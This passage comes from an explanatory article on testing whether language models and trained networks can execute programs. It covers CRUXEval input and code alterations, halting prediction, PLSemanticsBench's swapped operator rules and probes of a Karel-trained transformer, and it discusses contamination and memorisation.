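Xu and colleagues trained the final network only once, with a single random seed. That run succeeded, but one run can't show how often the same training would succeed with other seeds. On a different counting task, five of Lee and colleagues' networks, trained the same way from different seeds, had final accuracies ranging from 32% to 100%.

The experiment also covers only MicroPy, a language built for the purpose. The network's fixed vocabulary limits how many object and attribute names a program can use, and the program's text can't exceed 4,096 symbols. MicroPy can express any computation, but this network can execute only programs that fit within both limits.

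There is also no proof like the one for sorting, although MicroPy's rules are finite. Cai and colleagues could check every situation because their network received a few yes-or-no facts and started each call from the same state. The MicroPy transformer receives the whole text at every step, including definitions and values irrelevant to that step. The rules can therefore apply in too many situations to check, and any irrelevant symbol might affect the answer.

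Papazov and colleagues show that a proof is possible for a learned interpreter with a much narrower view. Their network reads one cell of a grid at a time, then writes a symbol and moves. They trained a version with 4,335 parameters on 75 traces of an interpreter running five small programs on inputs of up to five symbols. The trained network ran ten tasks, five of them with new programs, on inputs of up to 500 symbols, the longest tested.

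Papazov and colleagues then extracted a finite table of states and actions from trained networks of this type. They proved that the table matches the original interpreter for every program, input length and running time. Extending the proof to the trained networks themselves requires further assumptions about how stable the networks' internal states remain over long runs. Papazov and colleagues support these assumptions with experiments.

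## CRUXEval with altered inputs and code: large models whose training data are unknown

Xu and colleagues generated all the training data for the MicroPy network, so they could state how the test programs differed from it. Outsiders cannot do this for most large language models, because developers rarely disclose the training text. That text may include published benchmarks along with their answers, a problem known as benchmark contamination. When testers call a question "held out", they can only mean that they did not train the model on it themselves, because the developer may have done so.

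When a model's training data are unknown, testers can't establish whether a question is out-of-distribution for it. They can, however, alter published questions and compare the model's scores on the original and altered versions. A lower score on the altered versions may mean that the model had memorised the original answers, or that the alteration made the questions harder. If the score doesn't change, it didn't depend on memorised answers, although the model may still have memorised them.

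A model can't rely on a memorized answer when the input is new. But it may have seen the program itself, or thousands like it, in training, just as T5 may have seen COGS's withheld combinations in its pretraining text.

### Ten new inputs for each function

CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of short Python functions. The model has to predict what a given call to each function returns. This function is in the same style:

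```
def f(text, n):
    count = 0
    for c in text:
        if c != text[n] and c > "b":
            count += 1
    return text[n] + str(count)
```

The call `f("cadb", 1)` returns "a2". The "a" is the letter at position 1, and the 2 is the number of letters that differ from "a" and come after "b" in the alphabet, which are "c" and "d".

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered these questions in four ways:

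- They made small changes to the input, as in `f("cadb", 2)`, which returns "d1". They kept the 684 functions for which they had ten new inputs that ran normally.
- They collected changed inputs that raise an exception, an error that stops the program. For example, `f("cadb", 7)` fails because the string has no position 7.
- They rewrote the code without changing what it does, for instance by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding lines that have no effect.
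- They renamed the variables, using common names from 50 popular Python projects. The new names usually have nothing to do with what the function does.

They tested 14 models, including these five:

| | Original inputs | New inputs | Original code | Rewritten code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
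| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% |

The two baselines differ slightly because the first two columns cover only the 684 functions. The top three models date from the second half of 2025, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as a previous frontier model, so these scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

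Gemini 3 Pro's result is the easiest to interpret. The model did just as well on problems whose answers CRUXEval had never published, so recalling answers can't explain its 99% score. But the functions are short and the new inputs resemble the old ones, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle longer traces or deeper nesting.

GPT-5 Nano's score barely fell on new inputs but dropped nine points on rewritten code. Losing recalled answers can't explain the second drop, since the model did almost as well on new inputs, where it had none to recall, as on the original ones. The model may depend on familiar ways of writing code, or the rewritten functions may be harder to follow even though they do the same thing. A `while` loop, for example, often needs a counter that the original `for` loop handled automatically.

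### Why GPT-5.2 lost twenty points

Leaked answers could explain GPT-5.2's drop. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page, the model's knowledge extends to 31 August 2025, well after CRUXEval appeared. The answers could therefore have been in its training data, but the date doesn't show that they were.

At its new-input accuracy of 79.6%, the model would have missed about 139 of the 684 original questions, but it missed six. If recall explains the difference, the model remembered the answers to about 96% of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

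Spiess and colleagues also ran the questions with a different prompt, which told the model to consider exceptions and the types of all values, and replaced one of the two worked examples. They introduced this prompt for another purpose, but it provides the most useful evidence about the drop:

| GPT-5.2 | Original inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval's own prompt | 99.1% | 79.6% |
| Changed prompt | 76.2% | 76.0% |

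With the changed prompt, the advantage of the original inputs disappears. Part of the overall decline occurs because GPT-5.2 now wrongly predicts an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. These errors can account for the small fall on new inputs, but not for the 23-point fall on the original ones.

Spiess and colleagues conclude that even frontier models lack robustness. But changing the prompt and the input together left GPT-5.2's score at 76.0%, about the same as changing the prompt alone. If any change disturbed the model's understanding, we would expect two changes to lower the score more than one. Rewriting the code and renaming the variables also brought the score to about 76%. The model seems to score 76% to 80% ordinarily, with one exceptionally high score on the benchmark exactly as published.

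Leaked answers would produce this pattern only if the model's recall depended on the exact prompt. The changed prompt still contained the same function and input, so a model that had memorised the answers would probably reproduce at least some of them. GPT-5.2 may, however, have been trained on complete CRUXEval prompts and be able to reproduce the answers only when given those prompts.

An unintended difference between test runs would produce the same pattern. For example, the model might have reasoned step by step in the original run but not in the others. Spiess and colleagues report using the default settings for GPT-5.2 throughout, so such a difference would have to come from a mistake or a change on OpenAI's side. The published scores aren't enough to tell whether the cause was a difference like this or a leak.

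### Reasoning off by default

The default settings matter because they differ between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", so the model doesn't work through a problem privately before it answers. With this setting, the guide recommends asking the model to outline its steps, but CRUXEval's prompt tells the model not to output any extra information.

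GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro both reason by default. OpenAI's reasoning models from before GPT-5.1 use medium effort unless the user changes it, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* documentation. Gemini 3 Pro's default reasoning level is high, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The comparison was therefore probably between two models that reasoned before answering and one that had to answer immediately.

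This is a likely explanation for why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat GPT-5.2 by 17 points on new inputs. Spiess and colleagues hypothesize instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust. They don't discuss reasoning effort.

The default setting explains why GPT-5.2's lower scores are low, but it can't by itself explain the gap between original and new inputs, because it should have applied to both. A tester could separate the explanations by repeating every condition with the reasoning effort set explicitly. If GPT-5.2 again scored 99% on the original questions with reasoning off, leaked answers would be the likely cause. If it scored about 80%, the first run probably differed from the others. With reasoning on, scores near 97% on new inputs would show that the lower scores came mainly from the default setting.

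### Errors that cluster by function

Spiess and colleagues also measured strict robustness, the share of functions for which a model gets every new input right. If GPT-5.2 had the same 79.6% chance of success on every input, independently of the others, it would get all ten right for

0.796¹⁰ ≈ 10% of functions.

The observed figure is 56%. Other models show the same kind of difference:

| | New inputs right | All ten right, if independent | All ten right, observed |
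|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 10% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.6% | 71% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 94% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 41.8% | 0.02% | 16.8% |
| Nemotron 7B | 43.3% | 0.02% | 4.4% |

The errors therefore cluster by function. GPT-5.2 made no errors on 56% of the functions and got an average of 5.4 inputs out of ten right on the other 44%. It had no method that worked consistently on that second group.

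This makes it unlikely that the errors are mostly random slips. Some functions are harder for the model, for example because they include an operation it handles badly or a calculation too long to do at once. Similar averages can also hide large differences in reliability. In the last two rows, Nemotron 7B has a slightly higher average than Qwen2.5, but Qwen2.5 is reliable on almost four times as many functions.

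Ten correct answers don't prove that a model understands a function. The ten inputs are small variations on one original, so they may all lead to the same branch, and a shortcut that works for that branch would give the right answer every time. A stricter test would use inputs that together cover every branch of the function and run its loops different numbers of times.

### Exceptions and the number of decisions

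Inputs that raise exceptions seemed to be much harder, but most of the difficulty came from the prompt. CRUXEval's instructions require the model to complete the answer with a value, which leaves no obvious way to say that the program fails. Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report exceptions and an example of one:

| Correct exception identified | Original prompt | Prompt that mentions exceptions |
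|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.8% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 72.0% | 88.5% |

With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 did about as well on exceptions as on ordinary new inputs. Its original score of 14.8% was low mainly because it followed instructions literally.

Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions on each execution path, treating every loop check and every part of a condition as a decision. The example function therefore makes three decisions for each letter, or 12 for "cadb". Average accuracy across the 14 models fell from 58.5% on paths with at most one decision to 33.7% on paths with more than 27, but it stayed close to 48% on paths with 6 to 15.

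The longest paths come from only 75 functions, which may be hard for other reasons too. Most of the models in the average are also small. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that tended to do better on paths with more decisions. But it made only about 44 errors on the 6,840 new inputs, spread over about 19 functions, so a few unusual functions could produce that trend.

### Predicting whether a program stops

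Some of the altered inputs made a function run forever. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of these cases, GPT-5 Nano 28% and GPT-5.2 none. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) studied this ability on 2,328 C programs from a competition for verification software. The model has to determine whether a program stops for every possible input, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

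When the researchers sampled ten answers per program and treated any disagreement as "unknown", GPT-5 scored 3,520 out of a possible 4,079 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. The best specialised tool scored 3,685. Both language models used reasoning, unlike GPT-5.2 in the CRUXEval test.

A correct answer of "doesn't stop" earned points only if the model also gave a witness, a description of an execution path that repeats forever. A verification program accepted the witnesses for only 41% of GPT-5's correct "doesn't stop" answers. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the required structure, so formatting errors don't explain the rejections. The model often recognised that a program could run forever but didn't correctly describe how, so scoring only the yes-or-no answers would have overstated its ability.

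The competition's programs are public, so Sultan and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. They report that replacing the names of functions and variables did not reduce performance, but they checked this on a different benchmark and give no figures. They also found that performance fell on longer programs, and argue that this would be unlikely if the models had memorised the answers. This is weak evidence, because longer programs are harder to memorise as well as to analyse.

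A new answer format provides a better check. For 40 short programs that can run forever, models had to write a formula for exactly which inputs cause this. The published benchmark doesn't contain these formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% right on average, and 77% on another 40 programs with more complicated conditions. Remembering the competition's yes-or-no answers would not have helped, because models were already told that the program doesn't always stop.

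### Working back from a path to an input

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual task by giving models an execution path and asking for an input that produces it. Each path specified the result of each condition and the number of each loop pass. The 509 paths came from 210 solutions to LeetCode programming problems and contained 103 branch statements on average.

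The best model, o4-mini, found a correct input for 65.6% of the paths. The best model without reasoning, GPT-4.1, did so for 46.8%. Models with and without reasoning did about equally well on paths with fewer than 10 branch statements. Reasoning helped most on paths with between 10 and 50, and every model became unreliable beyond 50.

Contamination is a particular danger here because the researchers created the paths by running the example inputs printed in the problem descriptions. A model that recognised a problem could ignore the path and answer with one of the problem's two or three published examples. If it did this every time, it would be right on about 210 of the 509 paths, or 41%.

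Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the models weren't doing this. When the researchers removed the loop counts and the results of the conditions, no model got more than 20% right. The prompt still contained the function's name and the statements it ran, so a model could have recognised the problem as easily as before. The models also relied heavily on the loop counts and condition results, even though the next statement in a path often reveals which branch the program took.

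The researchers instead checked for memorisation by comparing accuracy on earlier and later problems. The training data of o3-mini end in October 2023, and its accuracy was 52.8% on problems from before that date and 46.9% on later ones. But the later problems have longer paths, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also did worse on them even though their training data extend past all the problems, so o3-mini's drop is not clear evidence of memorisation.

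More reasoning doesn't always help. In a separate task, models had to decide whether a path through a program was possible and whether it led to a division by zero. DeepSeek-R1 got 36.2% right, while always answering "division by zero" would have scored 71.9%. In one example, the model correctly found the division by zero, then kept reasoning and changed its answer.

### The same task in another model's code

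Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, kept the problem the same and varied which model wrote the code. They selected 152 programming problems from HumanEval that every model in their study had solved. Each model then predicted the outputs of its own solution and of the other models' solutions. It got credit for a solution only if it correctly predicted the outputs for all the test inputs, about seven on average.

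| | Own code | Other models' code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 48.7–53.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.7–55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 67.1–89.5% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 77.6–88.2% |

All solutions to a problem give the same outputs on its tests, so a model that remembered those outputs, or worked them out from the purpose of the function, would do equally well whoever wrote the code. Memorised answers therefore can't explain the differences within a row. The way the code is written affects how well a model does.

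The strict scoring makes the differences look larger than they would if each output were scored separately. If errors were independent, DeepSeek-V3's fall from 85.5% to 48.7% would correspond to a fall from about 98% to 90% per output. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes predicted most of a solution's outputs correctly but lost all credit because of a few errors.

To test whether unfamiliar style was responsible, each model rewrote the other models' code before predicting its outputs. On GPT-4o-mini's solutions, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 53.9% to 61.8%, still far below the 85.5% on its own code. On 328 newer and harder problems, however, rewriting closed most of the gap. DeepSeek-V3 got 48.8% on its own solutions, and rewriting raised its accuracy on the other models' solutions from 36.9–42.7% to 43.3–50.6%. The rewritten code didn't always do the same thing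 as the original, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of style.

None of these alterations changes what the symbols in a program mean, as PLSemanticsBench does.

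## PLSemanticsBench: programs whose symbols have changed meaning

A model that has learned the usual meanings of a programming language's symbols may still be unable to follow new rules. Ordinary programs can't reveal this, because they use the symbols in the usual way. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PLSemanticsBench to test for it. They give a large language model a program and the formal rules of its language, then change the rules so that, for example, `+` means subtraction.

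Researchers had already tested models on arithmetic whose symbols had changed meaning. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a test in which models add in base 11, where 59 + 37 is 95 rather than 96. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises this and similar tests, saying that performance dropped consistently and substantially even though the models understood the instructions. Programs make the test stricter, because a model has to apply exact rules many times in a row.

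### One assignment under two sets of rules

The programs are in C*, a small language resembling C. It has whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, `if` and `while`, but no functions or arrays. Thimmaiah and colleagues define it with a small-step semantics of 78 rules, each describing one small step of an execution. Leaving out the variable state, which addition doesn't change, Rule 9 is:

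```
 v3 = v1 + v2
---------------
 v1 + v2  →  v3
```

The step is below the line, and the condition for taking it is above. The `+` below the line is a symbol in the program, while the `+` above it is ordinary addition.

Suppose x starts at 0 and the program is `x = 2 + 3`. It runs in two steps:

| | Rules used | Program still to run | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | `x = 2 + 3` | 0 |
| Step 1 | Rule 4 (work on the right-hand side), Rule 9 (add) | `x = 5` | 0 |
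| Step 2 | Rule 5 (store the number) | nothing | 5 |

Now swap plus and minus. The rule for `+` becomes:

```
 v3 = v1 − v2
---------------
 v1 + v2  →  v3
```

Step 1 now turns `x = 2 + 3` into `x = -1`, and step 2 stores −1. This changes p(y|x) only if the input x is the program alone. The model also receives the rules, and a given program and set of rules always have the same correct output. The model therefore has enough information to work out that output by following the rules.

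### Swapped and unfamiliar symbols

The benchmark changes the standard rules in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of operators: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `<=` with `>=`, `==` with `!=`, and logical "and" with "or". Keywords such as `while` and `break` keep their meanings. The second replaces operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, an ancient alphabet that rarely appears in models' training data.

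In an earlier version of the study, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLSemanticsBench*, describe rewriting each program along with the rules. With swapped operators, the loop that adds 2 to x four times becomes:

```
x = 3;
n = 4;
while (n < 0) {
    x = (x - 2);
    n = (n + 1);
};
```

Under the swapped rules, this program still ends with x at 11 and n at 0, whereas under the usual meanings the loop would never start and x would stay at 3. All versions of a program go through the same steps with the same values, so a harder calculation can't explain a drop in the score.

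At one point the 2026 paper describes the programs as syntactically identical across conditions, but its prompts fit the earlier description. The prompts include a solved example that adds 10 and 23 to get 33, with a placeholder for whichever symbol means addition. In the swapped condition, the example therefore shows the model that `-` now means addition.

### Three sets of programs and three tasks

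Thimmaiah and colleagues adapted the human-written programs from C++ solutions to programming problems and replaced meaningful variable names with random strings. A language model translated the second set from solutions to Codeforces competition problems. A fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs for testing compilers, produced the third. These are the medians:

| | Programs | Lines | Loop nesting in the text | Loop nesting reached when run | Trace length |
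|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 162 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| LLM-translated | 165 | 106 | 1 | 1 | 180 |
| Fuzzer-generated | 165 | 794 | 6 | 1 | 190 |

A typical fuzzer-generated program nests loops six deep, but its execution enters only one level, and its trace is barely longer than that of a translated program. Most of its extra difficulty must therefore come from something else, such as the amount of text to search or the number of variables (one printed example declares 47).

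The benchmark has three tasks. A model has to predict the final value of every variable, list the rules needed to run a single statement, or write the full trace, including each rule and the variable values after it is applied. All three require an exact match.

### Final values on short programs

These are the shares of human-written programs for which six of the 11 models predicted all final values correctly, using the small-step rules:

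| | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason step by step | 68% | 65% | 3% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The scores under standard rules are little evidence that a model follows the rules it is given. GPT-5-mini got every program right without being shown the rules, because C* looks like C and the model already knows what C's symbols mean. Only the scores in the last two columns measure whether a model can follow the rules it receives.

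Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on priors (associations learned in training) instead of the supplied rules. The best evidence is the gap between the last two columns. QwQ 32B scored 86% with unfamiliar symbols, so it could look up new meanings and use them throughout a short program, but it scored 7% when the symbols already had other meanings. The unfamiliar symbols did less harm even though they replace keywords as well as operators, which gives a model more to look up. This suggests that the symbols' learned meanings interfered with using the new ones.

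The effect of step-by-step reasoning also fits this explanation. Under standard rules, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 24% to 65% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 25% to 77%. With swapped operators, it lowered their scores from 6% to 3% and from 5% to 2%. If the models had mostly been making careless mistakes, writing out the steps should have helped. But if a model uses the operators' usual meanings, writing out the steps helps it apply those meanings more accurately, so it gets the wrong answer more consistently.

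For the 2025 version, Thimmaiah and colleagues inspected failures by hand and found that the main cause was failure to use the new meanings. They don't report how many wrong answers exactly matched the usual meanings. A tester could count these by running each swapped program under the standard rules and comparing the results with the model's errors. For the loop above, an answer of x = 3 and n = 4 would show that the model had used the usual meanings.

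In a separate multiple-choice test, models had to match single rules with English descriptions. Most scored close to 100%, even when the rules had changed. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B did worst, at about 80% to 90%. Identifying what a rule means is evidently much easier for the models than applying it throughout a program when its symbols usually mean something else.

Scores also depend on how the rules are written. Thimmaiah and colleagues also defined C* in the K framework, a system for writing language definitions as rewriting rules. K needs one rule for addition where small-step semantics needs three. With swapped operators, QwQ 32B got 71% with the K rules and 7% with the small-step rules. This may be because the K rule puts the program's symbol and the operation it stands for on the same line. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, at 63% compared with 41%, so neither format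 is easier for every model. QwQ's 7% therefore depends on the rule format as well as the model's ability to override a habit.

### Knowing C and following new rules

A model's priors about C may be an accurate semantics of C, although the title of the 2026 paper contrasts priors with semantics. A programmer who knows C perfectly might also slip when `-` means plus, but the study has no human scores for comparison. A low score with swapped operators therefore shows that a model can't reliably set aside what it knows about C when its instructions require it, not that it has failed to learn what C programs do.

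Correct final values also don't show how a model used the supplied rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected by either change on short programs, so it must have used the rules in some way. It could have applied them one at a time, or it could have translated the program back into ordinary C, replacing `-` with plus, for example, and then executed it as familiar code. Both methods give correct final values.

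A dictionary is enough because every changed symbol stands for an operation that C already has. A harder test would introduce operations without a C equivalent, such as a `+` that adds two numbers and then adds 1 if the result is even, or a `while` that checks its condition only after every second pass.

### Longer programs, longer prompts and rare characters

On fuzzer-generated programs, even Gemini often failed:

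| | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 16% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57% | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 69% | 39% | 47% |

Swapping the operators lowered Gemini's score here by 30 points, although its results on the short programs show that it can follow the same swapped rules. The plain-language summary of *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* on the conference website describes one model as staying reliable when the rules changed. That isn't true of Gemini here, but it is true on human-written programs and nearly true on translated ones, where Gemini scored 94%, 87% and 93% in the three conditions with rules.

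The gap between swapped and unfamiliar symbols is also much smaller on these programs, at eight points for Gemini and six for GPT-5-mini. If old meanings were the main problem, unfamiliar symbols should have hurt performance far less than swapped ones. Any new set of meanings seems to become hard to apply when a program is hundreds of lines long.

Unfamiliar symbols also make the prompt longer, which may cause some of the drop in performance. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and a rare character may take several. The median fuzzer-generated program has 9,183 tokens in its standard form and 19,016 with unfamiliar symbols, as counted with GPT-4o-mini's tokeniser. The version with swapped operators has exactly as many tokens as the standard one, so neither prompt length nor rare characters can explain the drop in performance on that version.

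Thimmaiah and colleagues tested the effect of tokenisation by replacing the rare letters with symbols that take one token each. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy under small-step rules fell from 8.4% to 7.0%, and from 21.8% to 19.3% when it reasoned step by step. The first pair of scores is too close to zero to be informative, but the second is better evidence because the score had plenty of room to rise.

But this control has weaknesses. With the K rules and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini scored 18.1% on the original rare letters in this experiment but 38% in the main results. The difference is far larger than any effect of the new symbols, and the paper doesn't explain it. The control also used only one model and only the human-written programs, where the rare letters add about 60 tokens to a typical program.

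### Choosing rules and writing full traces

For the rule-choice task, Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models single statements from the human-written programs, along with the current variable values. They emptied the bodies of loops and branches so that models had almost no changing values to track. They report that models still relied on the usual meanings of symbols.

Their small-step results hardly support this. Swapping the operators changed no model's score by more than nine points, and some scores went up. QwQ 32B's score fell from 49% to 44%, while its score on final values fell from 98% to 7%. For the small-step task, a model can find the rule for `x - 2` by looking for the one that contains `-`, without working out what it computes. It needs the new meaning mainly for comparisons, where one rule covers a true result and another a false one. QwQ may often have found the right rule and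 then carried out the old operation. Some drops were larger with the K rules, such as o3-mini's from 93% to 65%.

Full traces were much harder. The best score was 35%, again from Gemini, and seven of the 11 models scored zero or close to it in every condition. But Gemini got that 35% with changed rules and 32% with the standard small-step rules, so the symbols' old meanings can't explain its failed traces. It predicted the final values of the same programs almost perfectly.

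Errors that add up over a trace may explain part of the difference, but the required format may explain more. Take a loop that begins `while (i < 2)` when i is 0. Evaluating the condition takes two steps, from `i < 2` to `0 < 2` and from there to "true". Rule 68 covers any step in a loop's condition, so a literal reading of the rules uses it twice. The solved example in the prompt lists it once:

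| | Rules from the start of the loop to its body |
|---|---|
| Literal reading | 67, 68, 28, 1, 68, 30, 70 |
| Solved example | 67, 68, 28, 1, 30, 70 |

A model that followed the written rules exactly would therefore fail on every such loop. To pass, it has to infer the convention from one example, despite being instructed not to skip any rules. The convention can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini scored only 25% with the K rules, which have no equivalent of Rule 68. A tester could separate the two kinds of error by also accepting traces that differ from the expected trace only in how often they list such rules.

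### PrEx: finding the rule that a program breaks

If long answers cause many of the failures, a task with a short answer should be easier. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues designed such a task, PrEx (Program Executability Prediction), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026). The model is given the rules and a program and must decide whether the program runs without an error. If it doesn't, the model must also give the number of the rule that covers the error.

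Marinov and colleagues started with 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench. They made five faulty versions of each:

- one with a `break` outside a loop;
- one with a `continue` outside a loop;
- one that divides by zero;
- one that takes a remainder after division by zero;
- one that uses an undeclared variable.

They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Ministral 3 and DeepSeek-Qwen families. These are the three strongest on human-written programs with small-step rules:

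| | Standard rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, told to reason step by step | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, told to reason step by step | 97% | 78% | 68% |

Across all the models and both rule formats, the median drop was 19 points with swapped operators and 32 with unfamiliar symbols. This order is the reverse of the one in PLSemanticsBench, which seems to be evidence against interference from habit. Longer prompts don't explain the larger drop with unfamiliar symbols, because Marinov and colleagues used symbols that take one token each.

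The choice of errors is a better explanation. Swapping operators does not change `break`, `continue`, the remainder operator `%` or variable declarations. The only error it disguises is division by zero, because `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`. A model that did not apply the new rules at all would treat this as ordinary multiplication, but it could still get the valid programs and the other four errors right, for a score of about 5/6, or 83%.

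None of the three models in the table reached 83% with swapped operators, and with the K rules their scores were 77% to 81%. A model that ignored the swap and also made some other mistakes would score about the same. Consistent with this, Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell in this condition. The small median drop therefore doesn't show that the models coped well with swapped operators, because most of the task didn't depend on them.

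Unfamiliar symbols, on the other hand, disguise every keyword. A model can't recognise a `break` outside a loop until it knows which symbols mean `break` and `while`. In this condition, accuracy fell more on the `break` and `continue` errors than on the others. To compare the two changes fairly, a tester would have to use errors that depend equally on both, or report the scores for division by zero separately.

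The scoring is strict here too. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B recognised that a five-line program took a remainder after division by zero, but it cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong. On the longer programs, models more often made the more serious mistake of declaring a faulty program valid.

### Newer models and a possible remedy

The PLSemanticsBench results come from models of 2024 and 2025. Besides the six models in the first score table, Thimmaiah and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two more DeepSeek models. PrEx adds newer small models but no leading models. The results therefore don't support claims about language models in general, especially since the strongest model tested had almost no trouble with changed rules on short programs.

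*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about imagined changes to the world. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 64.62. But those questions have no exact rules to follow and no single correct answer, so the score doesn't indicate how the model would do on PLSemanticsBench.

Training might weaken the habit. *Code over Words* (2026) describes a method for games whose rules can change during play. Its training examples pair identical game boards with contradictory rules, and the model has to write different code for each set of rules, so it can't rely on what the board looks like. Lake used the same principle on SCAN when he gave "jump" a new meaning in every training episode. A similar method for C* could pair the same program with standard and swapped rules. Testing whether a model had learned to follow rules in general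 would then require rule changes that the training never included.

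## Networks trained on Karel programs: looking for program states inside the model

Outputs can't distinguish two procedures that agree on every tested program, but the procedures' intermediate values may differ. For the loop that adds 2 to x four times, the step-by-step network has to compute 5, 7 and 9 before reaching 11, while the formula network needs only the starting values 3 and 4. If researchers found 5, 7 and 9 among a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and showed that the answer depends on them, they would have evidence of step-by-step execution that outputs can't provide.

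Bieber and colleagues could see some of their network's shortcuts in the path of its pointer, but an ordinary transformer doesn't have one. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard looked for program states in the activations of a transformer trained on Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid.

### A model that writes programs

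The grid is 8 × 8, and some squares contain obstacles or markers. The command `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn the robot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker. Jin and Rinard left out Karel's loops and conditions, so every program is a list of commands that run in order.

The training text contained 500,000 randomly generated programs of 6 to 10 commands. Each program came after five starting grids and the five grids that result from running it on them. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text one symbol at a time. The text included no grids from the middle of a run.

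The model therefore learned to write programs from examples of what they do, which is the reverse of learning to execute. Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of grids, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote produced the right result for all five starting grids. This score measures program writing rather than execution, but keeping track of the robot would help a model write correct programs. For example, if the robot is facing its goal from one square away, the next command should probably be `move`.

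Many of the test programs had also appeared in training, although the test grids were new. Only 5⁶ = 15,625 different six-command programs exist, and the training set contained about 100,000 six-command programs if all five lengths were equally common.

### Reading the robot's state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. Jin and Rinard recorded the activations as the model wrote each command and averaged them over the layers, which gave 1,024 numbers. They trained probes to predict three features from these numbers: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. The simplest probe was linear, so it only computed weighted sums, and two larger ones had one and two hidden layers. The accuracies below are geometric means over the three features.

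| Part of training | Programs written | Correct programs | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | mostly repetitive | about 10% | erratic |
| Third quarter | increasingly varied | 10% to 25% | reaches its minimum |
| Last quarter | varied | 25% to 92.4% | rises steadily |

Early in training, a probe could score well trivially because the model at one point output nine `pickMarker` commands for every set of grids, and these commands never move the robot.

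At the end of training, the three probes reached accuracies of 63.2%, 79.1% and 82.3%. Over the second half of training, a linear fit on probe accuracy explained 82% to 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs. We would expect this if the model used the robot's state to choose commands. But both measures rose over that period, so anything else that improved steadily would have shown a similar correlation. The comparison also included only about ten snapshots of the model.

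### A probe that executes the program itself

The main objection is that the probe, rather than the model, may be computing the robot states. The activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands written so far. Because Jin and Rinard trained the probe on correct robot states, it could have learned to execute the commands itself.

Their control changes what the commands mean. In PLSemanticsBench, the model has to apply the changed meanings. Here the model stays exactly as it was, and only the probe has to learn them:

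1. Keep the programs that the model wrote and the activations recorded at the time.
2. Give the commands new meanings.
3. Run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which produces different robot states.
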